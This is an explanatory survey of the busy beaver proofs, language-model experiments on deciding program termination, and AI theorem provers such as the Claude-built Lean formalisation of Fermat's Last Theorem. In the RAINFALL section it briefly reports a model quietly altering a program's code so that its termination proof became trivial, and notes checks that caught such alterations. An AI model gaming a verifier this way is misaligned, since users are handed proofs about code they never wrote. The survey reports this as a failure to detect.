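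There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the ten instructions of a five-state machine, but most are redundant. The proof therefore starts from a machine with no instructions and adds each one only when the run reaches it. If the instruction for the first step is "write 0, move right, stay in A", the machine moves right forever and never uses the other nine. This case covers about 794 billion machines. The proof also counts machines that differ only in the names of their states as one machine. That leaves 181,385,789 machines.

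### Detecting loops

The proof passes each machine through a series of deciders. A decider here is a program that always finishes and outputs "halts", "runs forever" or "unknown".

One decider runs the machine for a limited number of steps and records the state, the symbol and the position at each step. If the machine halts, the decider is done. Otherwise it looks for a sequence of states and symbols that occurs twice in a row. After its opening step, the two-state machine above produces this record, where B0 means state B reading a 0:

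    B0 (cell 1)    A1 (cell 0)    A0 (cell 1)
    B0 (cell 2)    A1 (cell 1)    A0 (cell 2)
    B0 (cell 3)    ...

The sequence repeats one cell further to the right each time. Each round begins in a cell that the machine has never visited, so there are only 0s ahead. Blanchard and colleagues prove from these two facts that every later round must go the same way. The machine leaves a growing row of 1s behind, so no configuration of the whole tape ever recurs, and a tool that only checked for exact repeats would miss the pattern. If the sequence repeats in the same place, the machine is cycling through the same configurations, and the decider detects that too.

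With a limit of 130 steps, this decider settled 96.7% of all the machines. About 86% of the loops it found drift along the tape like the one above.

### Closed sets and n-grams

Other machines run forever without entering a loop, or enter one too late for anyone to see it. Researchers can prove that some of these never halt by finding a closed set of configurations. The set must contain the machine's starting configuration and whatever configuration follows each member, but no configuration in which the machine halts. The machine can never leave such a set, so it never halts.

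The n-gram decider builds a closed set from a narrow view of the tape. It keeps the state, the symbol in the current cell, and the n cells on each side, and forgets everything else. With n = 1, the two-state machine starts as 0 [A0] 0, which means state A reading a 0 with a 0 on either side. The decider finds these views and what can follow them:

    0 [A0] 0   →   1 [B0] 0
    1 [B0] 0   →   0 [A1] 0   or   1 [A1] 0
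    0 [A1] 0   →   1 [A0] 0
    1 [A1] 0   →   1 [A0] 0
    1 [A0] 0   →   1 [B0] 0

Whenever the machine moves, a cell comes into view whose contents the decider no longer stores. A cell can't change while it is out of view, so the decider keeps a list, for each side, of the symbols that have dropped out of view there, and allows the new cell to hold any of them. On the second line the machine moves left, where both 0s and 1s have dropped out of view, so there are two possible results. Only 0s have dropped out of view on the right.

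Every view on the right of an arrow also appears on the left of one, so the set is closed. The machine could halt only in state B reading a 1, and none of the five views contains that combination, so it never halts.

The decider allows combinations that may never occur together, so it sometimes reaches a halting view that the real machine never would, and then outputs "unknown". A larger n rules out more of these false alarms but creates many more views to check. The most productive improvement was to attach to each cell a short history of the states in which the machine had visited it. This settled about 887,000 machines that the plain version had missed.

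### The remaining 6,837 machines

The table shows how many machines each method settled in the proof of S(5).

| Method | Run forever | Halt | Share of all machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the machine and detecting loops | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 | 96.69% |
| n-grams | 6,005,142 | 0 | 3.31% |
| Treating repeated blocks as repeating any number of times | 6,577 | 0 | 0.004% |
| Checking a closed set found by other means | 40 | 0 | under 0.001% |
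| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 | under 0.001% |
| Converting to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 | under 0.001% |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 | under 0.001% |

No decider could settle the 13 machines in the last row. One of them, Skelet #1, enters a drifting loop after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, and each round of the loop takes about 8.5 billion steps. Its analysts found this by simulating many steps at once. Skelet #10 keeps two counters that use Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) instead of powers of two, and would halt if the counters ever got out of sync. Skelet #17, which was solved last, transforms a growing list of numbers and would halt if the first two were 0 and all the others even. The Coq proof that this never happens is almost 7,000 lines long.

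So nearly all the difficulty was in a few thousand machines. Without the individual proofs, the project would have settled more than 99.99999% of the machines but not determined S(5). When a guarantee has to cover every case, a high success rate is therefore weak evidence that the guarantee is close to being established.

These percentages also don't estimate how often a tool could decide whether ordinary software halts. The machines have at most ten instructions, no input and no purpose. Most of them do nothing interesting, which is why 130 steps are usually enough. A termination prover has to handle much longer programs that take input. On the other hand, nobody designed Skelet #17, so Vardi's point that programmers have simple reasons for their loops doesn't apply to it. Exhaustive enumeration removes the bias from choosing problems, but only within this population of machines, which differs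 from real code in nearly every respect.

### From printouts to a checked proof

Brady's program for S(4) left some machines unsettled in 1983, so he went through long printouts of their runs and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none would ever stop. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, published a program of about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal that he said settled all but 43 of the five-state machines. In 2008 Joachim Hertel reported about 1,000 holdouts (machines not yet proved to halt or to run forever) and said he had settled 900 of them by hand. Blanchard and colleagues could not find Hertel's code or his hand proofs.

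The Coq proof confirmed that Brady was right about S(4). Skelet seems to have been largely right too, since all 13 machines that needed individual proofs were either among his 43 or among those he said he had solved by hand. But other people had no practical way to tell whether these results were right.

Tristan Stérin started an online collaboration, bbchallenge, in 2022. At first, its rules required every decider to have a written proof of correctness and a second contributor to reproduce its results. In the spring of 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released a proof in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq, which made those rules unnecessary. The Coq proof establishes that the deciders are sound and then runs them, inside Coq, on every machine in the enumeration. This takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

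The 40 closed sets in the table are certificates. Other programs found most of them, people built a few by hand, and Coq only had to check them. Most of the contributors had no academic post, and some were anonymous, but a reader who trusts Coq doesn't have to judge their competence and needs to check only a 121-line file that contains the theorem and its definitions. Coq experts also examined the proof to make sure it didn't rely on a bug in Coq. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate nearly all of the proof into Lean, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the project's monthly bulletin, and the last two machines followed within eleven days. With the proof in both systems, a flaw in one proof assistant is much less likely to have produced a false result.

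### Antihydra

S(6) is unknown and enormous. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives the current record, a machine that mxdys found in June 2025. It halts after more steps than a tower of powers, 10 to the 10 to the 10 and so on, in which the number of tens is itself far too large to write out. Even if somebody proved the exact value of S(6), nobody could run machines for that long to decide whether they halt.

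A worse obstacle is a six-state machine called Antihydra, which contributors isolated in June 2024. When they compressed its long runs of 1s into numbers, its behaviour turned out to be equivalent to this short program:

    x := 8,  score := 0
    while score ≥ 0:
        if x is even:  x := 3x / 2,        score := score + 2
        if x is odd:   x := (3x − 1) / 2,  score := score − 1

(Only one of the two lines applies on each pass.) Antihydra halts if and only if the score drops below zero, which means that more than two thirds of the numbers so far have been odd. The run begins as follows:

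| x | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 | 202 | 303 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | even | even | even | odd | even | even | even | odd | even | odd |
| Score after this pass | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 11 |

A little later come three odd numbers in a row, 681, 1021 and 1531, which bring the score down to 10.

If odd and even numbers turned up like heads and tails, the score would rise by half a point per pass on average. We can calculate the chance q that it ever falls below its current level. Half the time it falls at once. Otherwise it rises by 2 and then has to fall three levels, so

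    q = ½ + ½q³

The relevant solution is q = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. The score must fall s + 1 levels to drop from s to below zero, which has a probability of q to the power s + 1. Simulations have taken the score past one billion. The estimated probability that Antihydra will ever halt therefore has more than 224 million zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

This is still not a proof, because each number is determined by the one before, not by chance, and nobody knows how to prove that odd numbers never become far too common. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that a bad probabilistic model can predict with certainty that a machine will halt when it has already been proved never to halt. A sound tool has to output "unknown" for Antihydra, even if its users are confident of the answer.

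The project calls a machine a Cryptid if whether it halts depends on a mathematical problem that people believe to be hard. The wiki lists about twenty Cryptids with six states. Heuristics suggest that around half will halt, but after too many steps to simulate directly. One other has an estimated 2-in-5 chance of halting. No five-state machine is a Cryptid, which Blanchard and colleagues consider lucky.

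Cryptids also show that a checker's hardest cases need not be long or contrived. The proofs that every sound checker fails on some program use programs that contain the checker. Antihydra doesn't contain a checker, and the program above fits in four lines. To defeat a checker, someone can write a program that runs Antihydra and does something forbidden if it halts. Such a program is almost certainly harmless, but no current tool can certify that it is.

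### The six-state holdouts and the contribution of AI

The enumeration of six-state machines contains about 33 billion. The wiki had 1,303 holdouts left on 30 October 2026, or roughly one machine in 25 million. It also gives a lower figure of 608 "up to equivalence", which counts a group of equivalent machines once. Only the second kind of figure is available for most of 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Holdouts up to equivalence |
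|---|---|
| End of July | 1,064 |
| 31 August | 999 |
| 16 September | 855 |
| 30 September | 797 |
| 30 October | 608 |

The November 2025 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2025) gives a count of 1,416. If this figure also counts equivalent machines only once, as seems likely, the total fell by 57% in eleven months. A reader who compared it with the 1,303 from October would instead conclude that the total had barely changed.

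The monthly reduction grew from 6% in August to 20% in September and 24% in October. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) names the increasing use of AI solvers as a large factor. The August issue of *TMBR* (2026) reports that mxdys used a language model that month to write proofs for 20 machines, two of which reviewers had confirmed by the time of the bulletin. Sixteen of the others belonged to one family, and mxdys had solved that whole family by 4 September. The model had also written 32 other Rocq proofs and helped to find decider settings that settled ten more machines. But people also settled several machines in August by simulating them until they halted, and the bulletins don't record how many of the year's solutions depended on AI.

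AI helped finish a related problem. The Beeping Busy Beaver function measures how long a machine can run before it permanently stops using one of its states. In August, a contributor called carrino used Claude to settle the last 290 holdouts for four-state machines, which proved that the value is 32,779,478.

A result on a holdout is better evidence of ability than a result on a machine that people have already settled, because a holdout has no published proof to copy. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), a user who had Claude Opus 4.6 work on the proof of S(4) acknowledged that the published proof was in the model's training data.

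Google DeepMind used AI for a different step, translating a machine into arithmetic. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that simulates a machine and compresses its tape into blocks, so that 11011111111 becomes 1²01⁸. A Gemini model then proposes rules for how the exponents change, tests them against further simulation and drafts a proof, which another agent translates into Lean. For each of eleven six-state machines that nobody had analysed before, the system proved that the machine halts if and only if a Collatz-like process reaches a certain kind of state.

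It did not determine whether any of the eleven halts. Dos Santos and colleagues provisionally call them Cryptids, but they apply the term to any machine whose halting is unresolved, while the project also requires that people consider the question hard. Some of the eleven may turn out to be easy to resolve now that their rules are known. People had worked out Antihydra's rules by 2024, and whether it halts is still unknown.

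Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). They make the prediction partly in jest, because Radó and Brady were both too pessimistic. But proving S(6) requires settling every Cryptid among the holdouts, so even very rapid progress on the other machines won't be enough.

### Machines that encode conjectures

With more states, people can build machines that halt only if a famous conjecture is false. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A machine can go through 4, 6, 8 and so on, try all pairs of smaller primes for each number, and halt if no pair works. A 25-state machine can do this, and its builders verified the construction in Lean. Proving the value of S(25) therefore requires settling Goldbach's conjecture.

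A machine with 15 states can search for a counterexample to Paul Erdős's conjecture that every power of 2 above 256 contains the digit 2 in base 3. For the Riemann hypothesis, Blanchard and colleagues cite a machine with 744 states, and Joseph Shunia presented one with 120 in September 2026. Pagel describes the November 2026 Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which implies that both Riemann machines run forever. Goldbach's and Erdős's conjectures still appear to be open.

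The standard axioms of mathematics, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), can't settle whether some machines halt. For example, a machine can list all the proofs in ZF and halt if it finds a proof of a contradiction. Mathematicians believe that ZF is consistent, in which case the machine runs forever. But Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so ZF can't prove that this machine runs forever or establish S(n) for a machine of that size. A proof from stronger axioms could settle the question, but only for people who trust those axioms. This limit applies to both people and AI systems, however much computing power they have.

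How small such a machine can be is an open question, and AI has recently been used to push the number down:

- Blanchard and colleagues give 748 states as the size people have achieved, and mention later machines with 636 and 432 states that still needed verification.
- On 5 September 2026 theHigherGeometer (2026) put the record at 549 and suggested that AI companies should pay to reduce it.
- Between 22 and 30 September a user called Mira, working with GPT-6 Astra, announced machines with 387, 314 and finally 256 states. A formal proof that the last one works as intended was in progress at the end of the month.

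Some of these machines use ZF with the axiom of choice, which makes no difference here because adding that axiom can't introduce a contradiction. A 192-state machine, also found with GPT-6 Astra, followed in November. According to the project's bulletin, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), it halts only if a different set theory, New Foundations, is inconsistent, so it does not lower the record for ZF.

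The real threshold may be much lower. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZF can't determine even S(20). Dos Santos and colleagues acknowledge that they can only speculate about whether any six-state Cryptid is beyond ZF. Every machine shown to be beyond ZF was built for that purpose.

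## Experiments asking language models whether programs halt

A termination prover gives a definite answer only when one of its methods works, whereas a language model will give a verdict on any program, with or without a reason. Recent models are usually right, but they are much worse at supplying evidence that a checker accepts.

### Five models on the SV-COMP programs

In its main experiment, *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the 2,328 C programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025. About a third of the programs can run forever. All the models except GPT-4o reason at length before they answer. The prompt allowed the answer "unknown" and included a warning that a wrong "terminates" would lose the most points.

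Each model answered 20 times per program. The researchers used SV-COMP's rules to score single answers and then a cautious variant, which draws ten of the 20 answers at random and outputs "unknown" if any of their verdicts disagree. The table shows results for both. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's "runs forever" answers that are right with the share of programs that can run forever that it finds.

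| Model | Score, one answer | Score, ten agree | F1 for "runs forever", one answer | Unknown, one answer | Unknown, ten agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.97 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.96 | 0.3% | 8% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 0.80 | 6% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 0.78 | 2% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 0.49 | 26% | 30% |

GPT-5 and Claude both had an F1 of 0.98 for "terminates". PROTON won the 2025 category with 3,685 points out of a possible 4,079, ahead of UAutomizer with 3,334 and AProVE with 2,219. The cautious versions of GPT-5 and Claude would have come second and third.

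This is a remarkable result for general-purpose models that nobody had tuned for the task. But the scoring favors them, because correct "terminates" answers, which need no proof, account for about four fifths of the available points before weighting by category. The models also ran without the competition's limits on time and memory.

The cautious variant helped the weaker models most. Qwen's score rose from 225 to 2,895 because disagreement turned many of its wrong answers into "unknown", which carries no penalty. Its F1 for "runs forever" fell from 0.78 to 0.59, since F1 counts an "unknown" as a mistake. Voting removes errors that a model makes in only some of its ten answers, but not errors that it repeats in all ten.

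All five models did worse on longer programs. The programs that GPT-5 wrongly called terminating averaged about 13,500 tokens (word fragments), compared with 4,400 for those it correctly called terminating. Its errors also clustered in multi-threaded code, where several sequences of instructions run at once. It failed on about 15% of those programs, mostly by reporting that programs that halt would run forever, and on almost none of the programs in the simpler groups, which had loops, arrays or recursion. Sultan and colleagues don't claim that length or concurrency causes the errors, because long programs differ from short ones in other ways too.

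### Right answers with rejected witnesses

A correct "runs forever" earned its point only if a validator accepted the witness. Here is a program for which a witness is easy to write:

    x := any integer
    while x is even:  x := x + 2

If x starts even, it stays even, so the loop never ends. The witness is a graph whose nodes are program states and whose edges are the steps between them. The first edge leads from the start to the head of the loop. The second enters the loop and is labeled with the line of code and the assumption that x is even. The last represents x := x + 2 and returns to the head of the loop, closing the cycle. The witness doesn't have to specify a starting value. The validator, in this experiment UAutomizer, uses an SMT solver to check that a real run could follow the cycle forever.

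GPT-5 recognised about 98% of the programs that can run forever (roughly 790 of 800), but UAutomizer accepted only 41.4% of the witnesses for those correct answers (about 325). Claude's acceptance rate was 40.7%, and the other three models' rates were between 25% and 31%. Formatting explains little of these low rates, since all of GPT-5's witnesses were well-formed graphs and the rejected ones failed because of what they contained.

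The model may have had a valid reason for its answer even when its witness was rejected. SV-COMP accepts a witness if any one of several validators confirms it, so GPT-5 would have achieved at least 41.4% there. Conventional tools have the same problem to a lesser degree. In 2026, at least a fifth of PROTON's correct "runs forever" answers could not be confirmed by any validator.

Rejected witnesses also change when it pays to answer. The 94% threshold for answering "runs forever" assumes that every correct answer earns its point. If only 41.4% of them do, a model that is right with probability p can expect

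    0.414p − 16(1 − p) = 16.414p − 16

points, which is positive only if p is above 97.5%. (For a short program whose witness is almost sure to pass, the threshold is still about 94%.) The published rates imply that 96.9% of GPT-5's single "runs forever" answers were correct. Before the weighting by category, those answers therefore lost slightly more points than they earned, and GPT-5 would have done better to answer "unknown" each time.

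### A condition on the inputs

Sultan and colleagues suspected that the graph format was part of the problem, so they tried a simpler one. The model writes a logical condition that describes exactly which inputs make the program run forever. For the loop above, the condition is "x is even". The answer "x = 4" would count as wrong because it covers only one of those inputs.

The researchers wrote the correct conditions by hand for 40 short programs with at most two inputs, and used Z3 to check whether a model's condition was equivalent to theirs. Claude's first answer was correct 87% of the time, compared with 80% for the graph format on the same programs. CWM and Qwen improved by similar amounts. On 40 further programs with products and squares of variables, Claude's rate fell to 77%. Its wrong answers mostly left out a test that comes before the loop, or described only some of the bad inputs.

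Claude scored 80% with graphs on these short programs, about twice its rate on the full collection. This suggests that program length and complexity matter more than format.

The condition is also weaker evidence than a witness. Z3 compared it with an answer a person had already worked out. A new program has no such answer, so somebody would still have to prove that every input meeting the condition makes the program run forever. The experiment tests whether the model can identify when a short program runs forever, and it usually can.

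### A test on Python programs

An earlier test used running time instead of proof. For *CWM* (2025), the report introducing the model of that name, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team translated C programs from SV-COMP and the Termination Competition's database into Python and kept 115 that terminate and 115 that don't. A model claiming that a program could run forever had to supply an input. The claim counted if the program was known not to terminate and was still running on that input after five seconds.

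CWM and Qwen3-32B both scored 94% when they could reason first. When they had to answer immediately, they scored 37% and 49%, no better than the 50% they would have scored by always answering "terminates". The developers had expected the test to be hard because termination is undecidable, and the result surprised them. The time limit can only inflate the score, because an input passes if it makes the program run past the limit, even if the program would eventually halt.

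The team also warned that real software has hundreds or thousands of terminating loops for every endless one. If one loop in 1,000 is endless and a model is right 94% of the time on each kind, it will raise about 60 false alarms for every endless loop it finds. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, the same model would raise far fewer false alarms than correct ones, so its score would not reveal the problem.

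### Proving termination in a proof assistant

In *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, Medley and Manolios (2026) required a proof of termination, which the previous two experiments did not require when a model answered "terminates". They used ACL2s, a proof assistant that accepts a recursive function only with a proof that it terminates. The model proposes a ranking function, and ACL2s tries to prove that the ranking function's value falls with every recursive call. If the proof fails, the model receives the error or a counterexample and tries again.

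One test problem is a function f(a, b) on whole numbers that calls f(3a, 2b) as long as a is positive and less than b. Both numbers grow, but b/a shrinks by a third with each call. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b found the ranking function 3b/a, rounded down. This works because each call lowers 3b/a to 2b/a, a drop of b/a, which is more than 1 while the calls continue. The model succeeded in only two of 20 attempts.

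On 42 functions from a university course and past termination competitions, the same model solved 70% of the course problems and 93% of the competition problems. ACL2s's built-in analysis solved 65% and 63%, respectively. Many of these problems were public, so Medley and Manolios also generated new ones by combining existing functions. In the simplest combination, a switch decides whether the new function behaves like the first original function or the second. The sum of the two original ranking functions is a ranking function for the new function.

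The model often failed on such a combination even when it could handle both parts. Medley and Manolios took ten hard combinations and estimated how often the model would succeed if it solved the parts separately. On seven of them, it did no better than this estimate, and often worse, even with a prompt that explained how the combination worked. Sometimes it got stuck trying the constants 3121, 3122, 3123 and so on until it reached its length limit.

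ACL2s's built-in analysis is good at splitting a function into its separate loops. When it did the splitting and the model only had to find ranking functions for those loops, they solved 39% more problems than the model alone and more than three times as many as the built-in analysis alone.

### Results for later models

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (May 2026), Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues tested 14 models on SV-COMP programs of up to 400 lines, including 50 that terminate and 50 that can run forever. They asked only for verdicts and turned off extended reasoning where they could. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 98.5% of the terminating programs and 89% of those that can run forever. It recognised only 70% of the programs that can run forever when they had more than 100 lines, though there seem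 to have been just ten of these.

One of the programs that can run forever subtracts 2 from x until x is exactly 0, where x is an unsigned 32-bit number:

    while x ≠ 0:  x := x − 2

If x is odd, it goes from 1 to 2³² − 1, which is also odd, and never reaches 0. Mistral Large 3 correctly identified that the number wraps around, but answered that it must eventually reach 0. A more common mistake across all 14 models was confusing "can terminate" with "must terminate", which accounted for about half of the missed endless runs, according to a classification by Claude Opus 4.7. These errors came from misunderstanding the question, so a clearer prompt might help.

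For terminating programs, the gap between answering correctly and proving the answer has narrowed a lot. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes RAINFALL, a system in which a language model proposes a ranking function, UAutomizer checks it, and the model gets up to five chances to repair a failure. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 terminating C programs, compared with 311 for PROTON and 283 for UAutomizer alone. So UAutomizer could check many ranking functions that it had failed to find. On a subset of 170 programs, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than DeepSeek, with 163 proofs to 161.

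RAINFALL also has to check that the model has not changed the program. Li and colleagues show a case in which the model replaces x := x − y with x := x − 1, which makes the proof easy but worthless. Across the 170 programs, their checks caught three alterations to the code, 16 incomplete sets of conditions and five false ones.

RAINFALL doesn't try to prove that programs run forever, so it doesn't show whether newer models write better witnesses than GPT-5 did. In May 2026, models were still much worse at a related task, proving code correct, than at writing code. *VeriContest* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of competitive programming problems but could prove given code correct for only 13.8%.

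### Why the models do so well

The programs and their expected answers are public, so the models may have seen both in training. Sultan and colleagues give four reasons to doubt that memorization explains their results. Accuracy falls as programs get longer, reasoning models do better than GPT-4o, models can state the conditions under which a program runs forever in a format that isn't available online, and renaming functions and variables made no difference.

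The first two reasons are weak, because long programs are also harder to memorise and GPT-4o differs from the other models in more than reasoning. The new format is better evidence, though only for short programs. The renaming test used the Python programs, and renaming doesn't change a program's structure. Medley and Manolios's new problems guard against memorisation better, but a model that had memorised the ranking functions for both parts would still have an advantage. Memorisation probably contributes to the scores, but none of these experiments measures how much.

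Sultan and colleagues also ask why language models can compete with termination provers but still lose to conventional solvers on SAT, which is decidable. They suggest that undecidable problems depend on heuristics, which may suit language models. This is not very convincing, because SAT solvers also rely on heuristics. Their other suggestion is that many SAT competition problems are artificially generated, while SV-COMP's programs come from a community of contributors and mostly aren't designed to mislead. That fits Vardi's argument that most programs terminate for simple reasons. A model that has read a great deal of code will recognise a loop that counts to n and won't need to prove that it halts.

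If so, the models should do worse when a program looks familiar but behaves differently. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simpler task, predicting the result of small C programs, in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025). They gave models written rules for the language and then changed what familiar operators mean. Accuracy was up to 90% under the normal rules but fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when they altered the rules and made the programs more complex. Following strange rules is harder than reading ordinary C, so the result doesn't show that accuracy in judging termination would fall by that much.

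The termination studies include no such experiment. Sultan and colleagues leave adversarial rewrites, and rewrites that preserve a program's meaning, to future work. *Beyond True or False* (2026) found that correct verdicts about security flaws often rested on faulty reasoning, then tested models with 26 meaning-preserving rewrites, such as renaming variables and adding code that never runs. A termination study could also use pairs of programs that differ by a single character and have opposite answers. For example, changing the 2 to a 1 in the unsigned loop above makes it terminate for every x. A model that relies on a program's appearance would tend to give the same answer for both versions.

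RAINFALL's checks would still guard against false proofs for such programs, but they can't protect against a wrong verdict given without a proof. The 98% accuracy on SV-COMP's programs gives little assurance about code that someone has revised until the model's verdict is favorable.

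## Learned theorem provers in mathematics and software verification

A learned theorem prover combines a neural network with a proof assistant such as Lean. It must produce a proof rather than only a verdict such as "terminates", which can be wrong without anyone noticing. An attempt counts only if the proof assistant's kernel, the small part that checks proofs, accepts it. In 2026 these systems proved famous conjectures and verified software that people had never had time to verify. These successes are easy to confirm, but finding out how often the systems fail is much harder.

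### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

A Lean user proves a statement with instructions called tactics. Each tactic closes the current goal or replaces it with other goals. Here is a proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n²:

1. The tactic "induction on n" creates two goals. One is the case n = 0. The other is to prove the formula for n + 1 while assuming it for n.
2. The first goal is 0 = 0, which Lean closes by calculation.
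3. In the second goal, the assumption lets us replace the sum of the first n odd numbers with n². What remains is n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)².
4. A tactic for algebra closes this goal, and the proof is complete.

Splitting into even n and odd n would also have been a legal first step, but it leaves two goals no easier than the original. Every goal allows a huge number of legal steps, so trying them all works only for very short proofs. A learned prover uses a network to guess which few steps are worth trying.

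AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, is the standard example of a learned theorem prover. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes its method, which is based on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof's network proposes tactics for a goal and estimates how close the goal is to being proved. A search program uses both to decide which partial proof to extend next. If a tactic creates several goals, all of them must be proved, so the hardest remaining one determines how promising the partial proof is.

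Lean checks each proof the search completes, so no person has to grade the attempts. The steps of accepted proofs become training data, which makes the network more likely to propose similar steps for similar goals. The next round of search then finds harder proofs, which provide more training data.

This loop needs far more problems than people had ever written in Lean. The developers therefore had a model translate informal problems into 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). A bad translation would matter only to someone who wanted the answer to the original problem. It does little harm in training, because it is still a precise mathematical statement that AlphaProof can practise proving or disproving.

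A problem that the search can't solve provides no proof to learn from. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates millions of variants of the target and trains on those. The first problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how this can help. It asks for every real number α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

    ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even integers. An easy variant would assume that α is an integer. The sum is then αn(n + 1)/2. Taking n = 2 rules out odd α, and every even α works. A harder variant would assume only that α is at least 0 and less than 2. The full problem follows from this one, because adding 2 to α adds n(n + 1) to the sum, which is always a multiple of n. A prover that has learned to solve such variants has learned most of what the original requires.

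Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof solved three of that year's six Olympiad problems and AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, solved a fourth, which together amounted to a silver-medal result. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

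### From single tactics to whole projects

Choosing one tactic at a time is a slow way to build a long proof, and later provers work in larger units. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, drafts an informal argument, splits it into lemmas, translates these into Lean and searches for a proof of each. It reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad problems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that Axiom, the company behind another dedicated prover, AxiomProver, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups in the autumn of 2026. The original proof fills thousands of journal pages.

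General-purpose models have also become good at writing formal proofs. A coding agent such as Claude Code can read the existing files, write definitions and complete proofs, run Lean and revise its work when Lean returns an error, all without a separate search program. Much of the work in a large formalisation is choosing definitions, stating lemmas in a usable form and repairing proofs after a change, and a system that only proves finished statements can't help with those tasks.

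At first the agents needed a lot of supervision. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how Claude Code completed many complex proof steps independently but still needed a human project manager. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore had a similar experience using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to verify a component of Move, a language for financial contracts. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to supply the new proof strategies. According to slides from Lean's developers, the work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five or six months without AI, though nobody repeated the project without AI to check that estimate.

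Benchmarks measure provers' success rates, although the results go out of date within months. Aleph, a prover from Logical Intelligence, reached 99.4% on PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested on a newer set of 200 graduate-level problems, proved 33.5% of them. It had up to 40 turns per problem and could search Lean's mathematics library and run code. The contrast shows how much success rates depend on the choice of problems, as they did for termination provers.

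### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London launched a community project, which he expected to take years, to formalise a proof in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how a team of Claude agents completed a formalisation between 7 and 17 August 2026.

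Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, had helped to build. Prove2Me organises the work as follows:

- It stores the project as a graph of statements, each linked to the statements its proof relies on. An agent can see which statements still need proofs, and can use a statement before another agent has proved it.
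- It keeps statements and proofs in separate files, which saves Lean a great deal of work when something changes.
- It attaches a description in ordinary language to each statement, so that agents can find and reuse earlier results.

Before agents worked on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true. Lean would never have accepted a proof of a false lemma, but the agents could have spent days looking for one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, records that these checks caught several false statements early. The agents were worse at predicting their own progress. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major step, but they finished it that evening.

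The final proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the community's mathematics library. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem but no other mathematics, though they occasionally suggested priorities. The agents followed a published simplification of Wiles's proof, so the run shows that they can fill in and translate a known argument, but it is little evidence of whether they could have discovered it. For several of the deep theorems that the argument uses, the agents proved only the special cases it needs, which limits how much of the work other projects can reuse.

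The agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,511 of them, or 97%. This percentage leaves out failed proof attempts, so it isn't the agents' success rate.

The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A comparison program confirmed that its final statement matches Mathlib's, and Anthropic had a second, independently written kernel recheck it. This was a sensible precaution, since people found bugs in Lean's own kernel that year. Outsiders can repeat the check if they have a powerful enough computer. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof, his computer ran out of memory, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) mentions a larger project, with more than 50 million lines, and warns that the current way of rechecking proofs with external kernels doesn't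 scale to that size.

### New theorems and the number of attempts

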